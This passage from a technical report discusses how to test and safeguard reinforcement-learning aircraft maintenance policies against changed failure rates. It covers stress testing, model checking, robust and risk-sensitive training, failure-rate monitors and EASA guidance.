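A related method, importance splitting, suits failures that build up in stages, such as a growing repair queue. Each time the queue reaches a new length, the tester splits the simulation into, say, ten copies, continues them with different random events, and counts each as a tenth of the run it came from. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) uses splitting to estimate the unreliability and unavailability of repairable systems. Its method works with any distribution of failure and repair times, so it can handle parts that wear out.

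### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. A second RL program acts as an adversary to the policy. It chooses the random events, such as failures, late deliveries and extra missions, while the policy under test responds as usual. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, give the adversary's standard reward:

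- at each ordinary step, the logarithm of the probability of the events it chose;
- if the run ends without a failure, minus the distance to the nearest failure;
- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed reward, usually zero.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the adversary scores best by finding the failure with the most probable sequence of events. For a fleet, failure could mean having fewer than four aircraft available, and the distance could be the number of available aircraft above that limit. Suppose an engine inspection order (a 1-in-100 event) and a late delivery of parts (1 in 10) would together cause a failure. Their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, which scores −6.9. A chance cluster of breakdowns with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, so the search favours the inspection order combined with the late delivery.

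*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to look for near mid-air collisions that could occur under ACAS X, which the FAA developed to replace the existing collision-avoidance system. Moss and colleagues used it on part of a commercial flight-management system still in development. Their adversary chose waypoints and winds to produce inconsistent flight paths. It found more failures than random simulation did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

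Testers can exactly replay each failure the method finds and give it to the developers. But the method does not estimate the total probability of failure, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that the policy is safe. Delecki and colleagues note that such searches tend to settle on one failure and miss others. Fixing the failures a search finds may not improve reliability much either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

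### Model checking on a reduced fleet

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of failure instead of estimating it from random runs. It needs a model with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. Starting from the initial state, the software looks up the policy's decision, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until there are no new states. It then solves one equation for each state *s*:

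$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, x(s')$$

Here x(s) is the probability of eventually failing from state *s*, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from *s* to state *s′* under the policy's decision. The value of x(s) is 1 if *s* is a failed state and 0 if failure is impossible from *s*.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this to a policy that maintains three bridges on a shared budget for 20 years. The policy had a 3.55% chance of letting a bridge fail, whereas the best possible policy had none. The calculation took 51 seconds and covered only the 27,856 states that the policy can reach, out of 156,579 in the full model.

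Gross also found that the chance of failure more than doubled, to 7.5%, when the policy's input always showed the last four years of the plan. An average score could hide this weakness. The result suggests that the policy had learned to neglect maintenance near the end, when the consequences would fall outside the simulation. A fleet policy trained on 30-day episodes could learn to do the same.

The result is exact for the model, which can itself be wrong. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, assumed that inspections reveal each bridge's true condition, and tested a single training run. The method also requires discrete states and a policy with no memory.

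Size is a bigger obstacle for fleets. Twelve aircraft, each with nine possible damage levels, have about 282 billion combinations of damage, even without counting spare parts or repair bays. A tester would have to check a smaller model, perhaps two aircraft sharing one bay, and then justify applying the result to the whole fleet.

On a small model, however, this works well for testing changed failure rates. The tester keeps the policy frozen, changes the transition probabilities and repeats the calculation, which has no sampling error because it doesn't rely on random scenarios. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model checker that also accepts ranges of probabilities. A tester could enter a failure chance of 1% to 2% per flight and calculate the worst result within that range.

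### Checking the simulator against maintenance records

Errors in the simulator affect the results of all these methods. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and real failure rates into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real data, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces the first part and collecting more real data reduces the second, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

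They illustrate this with invented data on self-driving cars. The cars have 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but these data give only 83%. Unlimited simulated runs at the same rate would raise this to only 85%, because most of the sampling error comes from the 500 real scenarios. The simulator passes after it is improved and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

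In the same example, 50,000 further simulated runs give an interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. The comparison with real data showed agreement only to within 2 percentage points, so the real rate may lie outside this interval.

For a fleet, the equivalent check is a back-test. The tester fits the simulator to the earlier years of maintenance records, then runs it through the later years with the flights and repairs the planners chose. The simulated failures, repair times, queues and availability should match what happened. If the tester used a different policy's decisions, a mismatch could come from either the policy or the simulator.

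A small fleet produces little failure data. Twelve aircraft flying 161 hours a year each have about four failures a year of a component with an MFHBF of 500 hours. Four failures are compatible with a true MFHBF from about 190 to 1,770 hours, so a year of records is not enough to tell a doubled failure rate from a halved one. Records from a larger fleet of the same type would help if its aircraft fly in similar conditions.

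Back-testing the policy's own decisions is harder. If the policy would have replaced a part earlier than the planners did, the records show whether the part survived until its actual removal. If the policy would have kept a working part longer, the records don't show how long it would have lasted. They are therefore least informative about the policy's riskiest choices. The tester can estimate the missing outcomes with a model, but the estimates then depend on the assumptions that the records were supposed to check.

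*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash.

They also show that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. Their example log has 50,000 decisions and four errors, two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not separate the two kinds. Maintenance records need to distinguish parts that failed from parts that technicians removed on schedule and parts that turned out to have no fault.

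### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the policy receives live fleet data and records what it would do, while human planners continue to make the decisions. This tests things a simulator may leave out, such as late or missing data, fleet conditions absent from training, and recommendations that break a rule. The policy's recommendations should be fixed before the outcomes are known, and planners should preferably not see them, because seeing them may change their decisions.

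A disagreement between the policy and the planners is informative when the planners take the riskier option. If the policy recommends replacing a part and the planners leave it on the aircraft, how long the part then lasts shows whether the warning was right, as happened by accident in ReMAP's trial. If the planners replace a part that the policy would have kept, a workshop inspection can at least show how worn it was.

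Nine months of daily decisions for 12 aircraft amount to about 3,300 decisions. If none is unsafe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1 in 1,100 on the rate of unsafe decisions. The actual limit is higher because decisions about the same aircraft on successive days are not independent.

Shadow operation also cannot show what would happen if planners followed the policy. Their own decisions still shape the fleet, so the policy is never tested on a queue or parts shortage that it caused. Testing this requires a trial in which planners carry out the policy's recommendations, at first for a few aircraft and with the authority to overrule it.

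Collision avoidance offers a precedent for such a trial. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate their simulation. The system then flew in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months. Despite the extensive simulation beforehand, that trial showed that the alerting logic and the tracking software needed changes.

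## Can a policy be made to tolerate or detect changed failure rates?

Developers can prepare a policy for changed failure rates through its training, inputs, objective or permitted actions, and operators can watch for changes once the policy is in use. There is little evidence that these methods help. Studies of railway track and X-ray tubes found savings of a few per cent when deterioration rates were uncertain, but none of the aircraft studies described above measures how much any of the methods helps when failure rates change.

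### Training on many failure rates

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings between training episodes. To randomise failure rates, the program draws a new scaling factor ε before each episode and multiplies every component's MFHBF by it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the general objective, which is an average over the settings. For failure rates it becomes

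$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \varepsilon)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *p* is the distribution of ε, and *J* is the average score, as before.

The best available test comes from railways. *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a study with Swiss Federal Railways, plans track maintenance every six months over 25 years. Planners cannot observe the track's true condition, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The researchers fitted a model to 62 series of track measurements. As in their earlier *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (2022), the fit gives a weighted range of plausible values for each deterioration probability. They trained one policy on the average values and another on values drawn at random from that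 range for each episode, then ran both on 100,000 simulated histories that also used random draws.

| Method | Average cost | Cost of the worst history |
|---|---|---|
| RL, trained on average values | 14,901 | 205,100 |
| RL, trained on random draws | 14,648 | 168,600 |
| Planner using the same distributions | 14,526 | 197,050 |

Randomisation lowered the average cost by 1.7% and the worst cost by 18%. The difference in averages is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from lucky scenarios. But the comparison uses one selected policy of each kind, so luck in training could explain part of it, and the worst cost is a single noisy result from 100,000 histories. Randomisation also had little added cost to recover, because the policy trained on average values cost 14,677 when those values were correct and only 1.5% more when they were uncertain.

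The test histories came from the same distributions as the training episodes, so the result shows that randomisation helps when the developer has chosen the right range, but not how the policy would perform if deterioration fell outside that range.

Choosing a very wide range can harm training. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) warns that a badly chosen range can prevent learning, make results erratic or produce an overcautious policy. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that training may not settle on a good policy if the environments differ too much. One remedy from robotics is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves.

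### Optimising for the worst rate

A robust Markov decision process does not average over possible failure rates. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie somewhere in an uncertainty set 𝒰. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

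For each policy π, the inner minimum is the lowest expected reward over the transition probabilities *P*. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The earlier regret example, in which the policy is a single replacement age, shows how this affects maintenance. Suppose ε could be 0.5, 1 or 2. The table gives the cost per 1,000 hours for three ways of choosing one age in advance, and for a planner who knows ε.

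| How the age is chosen | Age (hours) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the original rate | 380 | 12.3 | 3.95 | 2.8 |
| Best average over the three values | 270 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Best worst case | 190 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Best for each ε, if known | 190, 380 or 765 | 7.9 | 3.95 | 2.0 |

Averaging, as domain randomisation does, removes about three quarters of the avoidable cost at ε = 0.5 and adds 11% at the original rate. Using the worst-case age removes all the avoidable cost at ε = 0.5 but adds 42% at the original rate. It means replacing about twice as many parts as necessary, although it cuts failures by three quarters. In a fleet with few spare repair bays, the extra work could cause a queue.

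The worst-case age of 190 hours is also the best age for ε = 0.5. This is an instance of a general result that Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) prove in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. For the uncertainty sets they study, some optimal robust policy is also the ordinary optimal policy for one member of the set. The chosen age therefore depends heavily on the harshest rate in the set. If the set went down only to ε = 0.8, the chosen age would be about 305 hours, and the extra cost at the original rate would fall from 42% to 5%.

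The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its width. Many robust methods let the worst case vary independently from state to state, even if a single cause, such as salty air, determines how fast parts wear in every state. This makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be. Goyal and Grand-Clement instead link the uncertain probabilities through common factors. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), which includes a machine replacement problem, uses a parameter between 0 and 1 to set how far the true probabilities may lie from the observed ones. The user still has to decide how much uncertainty is realistic.

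Minimising the largest regret is a less cautious alternative. In the replacement example, it gives a replacement age of about 290 hours, with a cost never more than about 1.6 units above the best possible. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) includes a maintenance benchmark for this approach, but it varies only the prices of repair and replacement, not the deterioration probabilities. There appear to be no published tests of robust Markov decision processes on an aircraft fleet with changed failure rates.

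### Estimating the rate from incoming data

A policy that received an up-to-date estimate of the failure rate could adjust to it instead of using one compromise for all rates. Bayesian updating is a standard way to make this estimate. It starts from a prior, a distribution expressing the operator's beliefs before new data arrive, and revises it as failures occur.

For a component that fails at a constant rate, the usual prior is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. It carries the same weight as a record of α failures in β flight hours. After *k* more failures in *t* more hours, the parameters become α + k and β + t, and the estimated rate is

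$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + t}$$

Structural components in Smart Commander's simulator have an MFHBF of 500 hours, so a prior for them could be worth four failures in 2,000 hours. Twelve aircraft that each fly 161 hours a year accumulate 1,932 hours, and will have about eight failures in that time if the true MFHBF has dropped to 250 hours.

| Data | Failures, including prior | Flight hours, including prior | Estimated MFHBF (hours) |
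|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 4 | 2,000 | 500 |
| After one year | 12 | 3,932 | 328 |
| After two years | 20 | 5,864 | 293 |

After a year, the estimate has moved about two thirds of the way from 500 to 250 hours. But the 95% range is about 200 to 630 hours, which still includes the original value of 500.

A long record makes the estimate respond even more slowly, because the formula assumes that the failure rate has never changed. After ten years at the original rate, with 39 failures, the same bad year would lower the estimated MFHBF only to 456 hours. The operator can give old records less weight, for example by halving α and β each year, but the estimate then fluctuates more when the failure rate is constant.

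Wear measurements provide information much faster than failures do. *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (Verleijsdonk, Drent and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train policies for groups of machines. Each machine has a component that accumulates damage from random shocks and fails when the damage reaches a limit. The frequency of shocks and the damage per shock differ between components and are unknown when a component is installed. In the simulations, an average component supplies about 20 observations before it fails, one for each shock.

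The policy receives each component's damage, age and number of shocks, along with Bayesian estimates of its two unknown parameters. Machines share a set-up cost, so replacing a half-worn component while the crew is already on site can save money. The main baseline is a rule with two damage thresholds, one for starting maintenance and a lower one for joining maintenance already due. The learned policies cost 4.1% less than this rule in one simulated case and 7.1% less in another, where components varied more and failures were more expensive. Knowing the true parameters would have saved only about another 1%.

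Verleijsdonk and colleagues then used wear records from 52 hospital X-ray tubes, fitting their model to 10 and testing the policies on the other 42. The table gives the total discounted cost, in units of one planned replacement.

| Policy | 1 machine | 2 machines | 5 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained with Bayesian estimates | 4.28 | 13.68 | 31.44 |
| Learned, trained with true parameters | 6.16 | 16.62 | 39.66 |
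| Two-threshold rule | 4.72 | 14.34 | 33.51 |
| Bayesian rule that treats each machine separately | 4.18 | 14.02 | 34.29 |

For five machines, the policy trained with estimates cost 6% less than the threshold rule, while a policy trained with the true parameters but tested with estimates cost 18% more. Adding a failure-rate estimate to an already trained policy could therefore make it worse. The policy has to learn from estimates that contain realistic errors.

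This was also a modest test of distribution shift. With five machines, both the better learned policy and the threshold rule cost about 27% more on the real tubes than in the fitted simulator. The cost of letting every tube fail rose by only 1.5%, which suggests that the simulator's average tube life was about right but its failures were easier to anticipate than real ones. The learned policy kept its lead of about 6%. However, the model assumes that a component's parameters never change during its life, so the study does not show how quickly a policy would respond to a change in service. The method also would not help much with parts that fail without measurable wear, such as the avionics in Smart Commander's simulator.

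Another option is to give the network a memory, so that it could infer the failure rate. The railway study offers some evidence against relying on this. A policy that received a calculated probability for each possible track condition cost 14,677, while the better of two networks with memory cost 17,196. Those networks had to infer the track's condition rather than its rate of deterioration, but the rate would probably be harder to infer.

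### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, so it can produce a policy with a small chance of a very bad month if the average is good enough. Risk-sensitive RL gives bad outcomes more weight. Suppose a repair costs 8 now, while deferring it carries a 5% chance of a failure that costs 100. Deferral costs 5 on average, so an ordinary RL policy defers. A policy that minimises the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes repairs, because deferral costs an average of 50 in those outcomes. If the chance of failure has risen to 10%, deferral costs 10 on average, so repairing is also the better choice on average cost.

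The average of the worst tenth of outcomes equals the worst average that could result if any outcome could be up to ten times as likely as it is in the simulator. A risk-sensitive policy therefore has some margin for misjudged failure rates. But this margin covers only outcomes that can occur in the simulator, and if the rates are correct, the policy pays 8 when 5 would have been enough on average.

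Distributional RL provides the information for such decisions by estimating the whole spread of returns from each action, whereas an ordinary Q-network estimates only the average. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment*, Yasuno (2026) trained a network that represents this spread with 51 quantiles. The network is used to choose whether to leave, repair or replace each of three industrial pumps, aged from six months to almost 20 years. Yasuno compared safety-first, balanced and cost-efficient strategies.

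The safety-first strategy had the highest reported "return on investment", at 3.91, against 1.45 and 2.04 for the others. This figure is a simulated reward of 7,891 divided by a cost of 2,016. The reward consists largely of points, such as 20 for each pump in normal condition, though Yasuno interprets the ratio as $3.91 of operational value for each dollar of maintenance. It is also unclear how much more safety-first costs than the cost-efficient strategy, since Yasuno says 31% but the totals in the main results table imply 51%.

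The study claims improvements of 25–100% over conventional methods, but its results include no conventional policy for comparison. They also include no ordinary Q-network, so they do not show what the distributional method added. The failure rates also stayed the same after training. The study is therefore not evidence that distributional RL makes a policy tolerant of changed failure rates.

A cruder way to encourage caution is to exaggerate the failure penalty during training. Lee and colleagues multiplied it by ten in their bearing study, but all six bearings still failed under DQN at every actual penalty up to 5,000, and the effect on PPO was inconsistent. The researchers suggest risk-sensitive RL as a possible improvement but did not test it.

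### Forbidding some decisions

An action mask can stop a policy from exceeding a life limit to reduce cost. For a policy that chooses actions by probability, the mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a reason to apply the mask during training too. Without the mask, learning to avoid forbidden actions in some states can also make the policy less likely to choose permitted actions in states it has not yet visited.

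If the mask encodes the rule correctly and receives accurate flight hours, the policy cannot defer an inspection illegally, whatever the failure rate, because the mask counts hours and makes no prediction. Some other constraints do depend on the failure rate. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) handles hard constraints by adding quantities such as the remaining budget to the state, and soft constraints with an adjustable penalty. A soft constraint might limit the average number of failures. Training raises the penalty until the policy meets the limit in the simulator, so the policy may exceed the limit if real parts fail more often than in the simulator.

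A mask cannot ensure that there is enough repair capacity. Suppose a base has two inspection docks, each inspection takes five days, and five aircraft will reach their limits in ten days. The docks can finish only four inspections in time. A mask that acts on the due date will ground the fifth aircraft, which is safe but reduces availability. To avoid this, the software needs a planner that predicts the shortage and brings aircraft in early.

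A mask may also enforce a limit that no longer suits the failure rate. In the replacement example, it would still enforce a limit of 380 hours after component lives had halved, when the limit should be much lower. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports that masks based on rules of thumb greatly improved a policy for scheduling a paint shop, but warns that enforcing a poor rule can make performance worse. A limit set for the old failure rate could become such a rule.

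Lee and colleagues measured the effect of a mask, but with unchanged deterioration. At a failure penalty of 5,000, the mask cut PPO's failures from 2.6 to none but raised its cost from 47,427 to 58,846, which was 20% above the planner's. At a penalty of 10,000, PPO still averaged 1.1 failures with the mask, and its cost rose by 35%. In a variant where each serviced bearing received a random new life, masked PPO averaged between 1.2 and 2.7 failures, depending on the penalty. A stricter mask could in principle have prevented many of these failures by requiring the crew to service the bearing that was close to failure.

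### Watching for a change in service

A monitor compares the number of failures with the number expected at the failure rates used to train the policy, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In the fleet of 12 aircraft, the structural components should fail on average 3.9 times a year at the original rate and 7.7 times if the rate doubles. The table is based on the assumption that failures occur independently.

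| Failures in a year that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 19% | 78% |
| 8 or more | 4% | 51% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 25% |

A small fleet has too few failures of any one component for an alarm threshold to work well. Counting failures across all five component groups helps if their rates rise together. At unchanged rates, the fleet should have about 13 failures in three months. An alarm set at 20 has a 5% chance of going off if the rates have not changed and a 92% chance if they have doubled. But the combined count could easily miss a change in one component. An operator can monitor both the combined count and individual components, and share data with other fleets of the same type, although each additional monitor adds false alarms.

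A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score, so the operator does not have to wait until the end of the year to detect a change. To detect a doubling of the structural failure rate, the score rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) at each failure and falls by 1 for every 500 flight hours, but never drops below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A cluster of failures can trigger the alarm within weeks, though a higher threshold still means fewer false alarms and slower detection.

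Good preventive maintenance makes a change in failure rate harder to notice. With replacement at 380 hours, the component in the replacement example would fail about once every four years in this fleet at the original rate, and only about twice a year if its life halved. The monitor should therefore also use wear measurements and the condition of removed parts, and it has to allow for planned removals when calculating expected failures.

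Another kind of monitor detects disagreement among several policies. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that hand control to an expert when the policies' choices vary too much. The paper's own method needs no expert. It gives each network a different random subset of the sensor readings, so a faulty sensor affects only some networks, and continually adjusts all of them towards a consensus that favours the most confident ones. In simulated control tasks, this restored performance to near its original level after a sensor fault.

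The method is more promising for faulty sensors than for changed failure rates. If every network was trained on the same old rates, they could all agree on an outdated decision. The networks also keep changing in service, so test results from the original version would no longer apply to the one in use.

After an alarm, the operator needs a fallback schedule that assumes a higher failure rate, because one designed for the old rate would have the same problem as the policy. In the replacement example, the fallback could be to replace components at 190 hours instead of 380. Per 1,000 hours, this switch reduces cost by about 4.4 units if component lives have halved, but increases it by about 1.65 units if the alarm is false. On cost alone, the operator should switch once the probability that lives have halved exceeds about 27%. The threshold should be lower if a failure could endanger an aircraft.

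A planner can replace the fixed schedule, but someone must supply a new failure rate while the data are still sparse. After the bad year in the earlier example, the plausible MFHBF ranged from 200 to 630 hours. The planner could start with a value near the lower end and relax that assumption as more data arrive, provided there are enough bays and spares for the extra work. The operator can also retrain the policy at the new rate, but the retrained policy would need fresh evidence before use, so the operator may have to rely on the fallback for some time.

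## What do aviation rules require of a learned maintenance policy?

No aviation authority appears to have adopted binding rules specifically for maintenance policies trained by reinforcement learning. An airline that used such a policy would still have to follow the ordinary rules on aircraft maintenance, which make it responsible for the schedule whether a planner or a neural network proposed it. European regulators have published advisory objectives for machine learning and proposed formal specifications, but they wrote most of this material for networks that learn from collected data. They did not extend it to reinforcement learning until June 2026, when they published a draft.

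### Duties that apply to any planning method

In the EU, Regulation 1321/2014 sets binding rules on continuing airworthiness, the work that keeps an aircraft safe to fly after it enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its published answers to operators' questions that a licensed airline must be approved as a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO). The CAMO decides what maintenance each aircraft needs, when, by whom and to what standard, and an approved maintenance organisation does the work. A learned scheduling policy would be one of the CAMO's tools, and the CAMO would be responsible for the result.

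The policy would have to work within the approved maintenance programme. Any permitted overrun is normally deducted from the next interval, so the policy could not gain flying time by repeatedly extending intervals.

The regulation also requires a response when failure rates change. Point M.A.302 requires periodic reviews of the maintenance programme and requires the CAMO to amend it when operating experience shows a need. For airliners and other complex aircraft, a maintenance programme that relies on condition monitoring or on the industry's standard logic for choosing maintenance tasks must include a reliability programme. Typically, the CAMO compares failures and unscheduled removals with alert levels, investigates any component that exceeds its level, and may then shorten an inspection interval.

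That response can create a distribution shift. Suppose a structural part starts failing twice as often and the CAMO cuts its inspection interval from 500 to 250 flight hours. An action mask can enforce the new limit the same day, but the network learned to plan with half as many of these inspections and now has to fit the extra ones into the same repair bays. The CAMO should therefore retest the policy whenever it amends the programme, even if the software hasn't changed.

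An operator needs records of past failures to check its simulator. EASA requires a CAMO to keep detailed maintenance records until equivalent work supersedes them, and for at least three years. In three years, the 12-aircraft fleet described earlier would have only about 12 failures of a component with an MFHBF of 500 hours. An operator that plans to use a learned policy should therefore keep its records longer than the minimum.

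### Where does a scheduling policy fall on EASA's levels?

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It is advisory and is meant to give applicants an early view of what the agency is likely to expect. EASA classifies AI systems by how people and software divide decisions. The examples in the last column apply EASA's definitions to fleet maintenance.

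| Level | Division of decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The software supplies information and a person decides | The network estimates which aircraft are likely to fail next week |
| 1B | The software suggests decisions and a person makes them | The network recommends a schedule, and a planner accepts or changes it |
| 2A | The software acts within a fixed division of tasks, under full human oversight | The network books hangar slots, and a planner can cancel any booking |
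| 2B | Person and software pursue a shared goal and reassign tasks as they go | The network and a planner rework the schedule together after a breakdown |
| 3A | The software decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely | The network runs the schedule and alerts a planner to problems |
| 3B | The software decides and acts with no human involvement | The network runs the schedule alone |

The same network could operate at any of these levels, because the level depends on how people use it. Smart Commander acts at level 3B in its simulator. IAG's engine-maintenance tool gives suggestions to maintenance teams, so it seems closest to 1B. Issue 02 covers only levels 1 and 2.

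EASA's closest example to a scheduling policy concerns corrosion. Operators now inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they adjust from time to time based on inspection findings. EASA describes a model that would instead estimate the risk in each area of each aircraft. Its inputs would include the aircraft's exposure to rain, de-icing agents and pollutants, the cargo it has carried, such as seafood, and inspection findings from the whole fleet. The CAMO could then inspect heavily exposed areas sooner and others later. However, if the approved programme sets a fixed interval, the CAMO would have to amend the programme before it could inspect later.

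EASA classifies this model as level 1A because it only informs the maintenance engineer, who still has to weigh where the aircraft will be, whether the hangar has space, and which tasks to combine. EASA says the system would reach level 1B if it supported the decision on when to inspect, and could reach 3A if it scheduled inspections without involving anyone at the CAMO. A learned scheduling policy makes the trade-offs that EASA leaves to the engineer, so it would be at least level 1B.

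EASA's example describes and classifies the system but does not work through what evidence the corrosion model would need, so a developer cannot use the example as a template for testing.

For maintenance, Issue 02 covers systems that help to schedule or perform tasks meant to detect or prevent unsafe conditions, such as the mandatory inspections in an aircraft's airworthiness limitations. It also covers systems for tasks that could create an unsafe condition if done badly. A network that orders spare parts or assigns missions would probably fall outside this scope. However, an operator seeking approval for only the Maintenance Commander in Smart Commander would need a safety assessment that considers all four of its networks together, because the missions that the other networks accept determine how soon aircraft reach their inspection limits.

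### Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool

According to an EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, an operator may not need to qualify a tool whose outputs are "fully and independently verified". Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that it is dependable enough for its use. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is a statement of policy, not a binding rule. EASA slides from November 2025 show AI-based tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

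Legality is the easy thing to verify about a maintenance schedule. A short conventional program can compare each task's date with its limit and reject any schedule that exceeds a limit. Like an action mask, this check needs no forecast.

A policy's choices within the limits are much harder to verify. Suppose a policy keeps postponing the replacement of a part that may stay on the aircraft as long as its measured condition is acceptable. A reviewer has no fixed date to check against and would need a separate forecast of when the part will fail. The case for skipping qualification is therefore strong for fixed-interval tasks but weak for condition-based ones. It also weakens for fixed-interval tasks if failure rates rise before the CAMO has shortened the intervals, because the old limits then leave a smaller safety margin.

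A planner who approves each schedule does not necessarily verify it. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In Issue 02, EASA gives the example of an inspector who is confident in the software and may look less carefully at an image it has marked as free of damage.

Running a conventional planner alongside the network would be a more reliable check. Tseremoglou and colleagues' integer program took under half a minute a day for 40 aircraft, so computing time is no obstacle. The operator could flag every safety-related task on which the two plans differ. But the check is independent only if the planner uses its own, current failure rates, because two methods that rely on the same outdated forecasts can produce the same error, which the comparison would miss.

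### Learning assurance

Engineers normally assure aviation software by writing down what it must do and tracing each requirement to the code. They cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which it defines as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must also meet its requirements, perform well on inputs that were not in its training data, and keep working under difficult conditions.

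The process is W-shaped. In the first half, developers set requirements, collect and check data, and train and test the model. In the second, they convert the trained model into the software that people will use and test it again, because conversion can change its behaviour. For example, a neural network for fleet maintenance would need retesting if it were later run at lower numerical precision.

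Developers also have to declare the conditions the system is meant to work in. EASA calls these the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. The ODD guides which data developers collect, what they test, and what the operator monitors in service. The range allowed for one condition can depend on another. For instance, a fleet policy's ODD might include doubled failure rates only when at least five of six repair bays are open.

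Writing an operational design domain (ODD) in enough detail is still a research problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a table format for ODDs and applies it to a neural-network collision-avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but maintenance planning would need different parameters.

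EASA expects more evidence where the possible harm is greater. Engineers assign aircraft systems assurance levels that run down from A, the level for the most critical functions. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at level C or below. It will accept unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, only at level D. EASA also will not accept a learned component's place within a larger system as a reason to lower its level.

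These levels do not transfer neatly to planning software, which does not run on the aircraft. Under the more general test in EASA's 2026 paper, assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the tool. By that standard, a policy that schedules turbine disk inspections needs far more evidence than one that schedules cabin repairs, even if both use identical neural networks.

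### What EASA asks about generalisation

A model generalises if it does about as well on new cases as on those it learned from. In objective LM-04 of Issue 02, EASA asks applicants for a numerical limit on the difference. If *E*_in is the error in training and *E*_out the expected error in operation, the applicant has to support a statement of the form

$$P\left(\,|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon_g\right) > 1 - \delta$$

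Here ε_g is the largest acceptable gap (unrelated to the scaling factor ε), and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. One classical result, which EASA cites, gives the limit

$$\varepsilon_g = \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

*N* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. Suppose δ is 5% and *d* is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network. With a million examples, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap is 23 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes. Reducing the limit to one point would require about 1.25 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

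A simulator can produce that many examples. Vos and colleagues' five million simulated years contain about 1.8 billion daily decisions. But the formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from real operating conditions. Successive days in one simulated fleet are not independent, and simulated conditions are not real ones. The formula also needs a definition of error. RL has no list of correct answers, so the applicant would have to define an error, for example as a month in which fewer than 70% of the aircraft are available.

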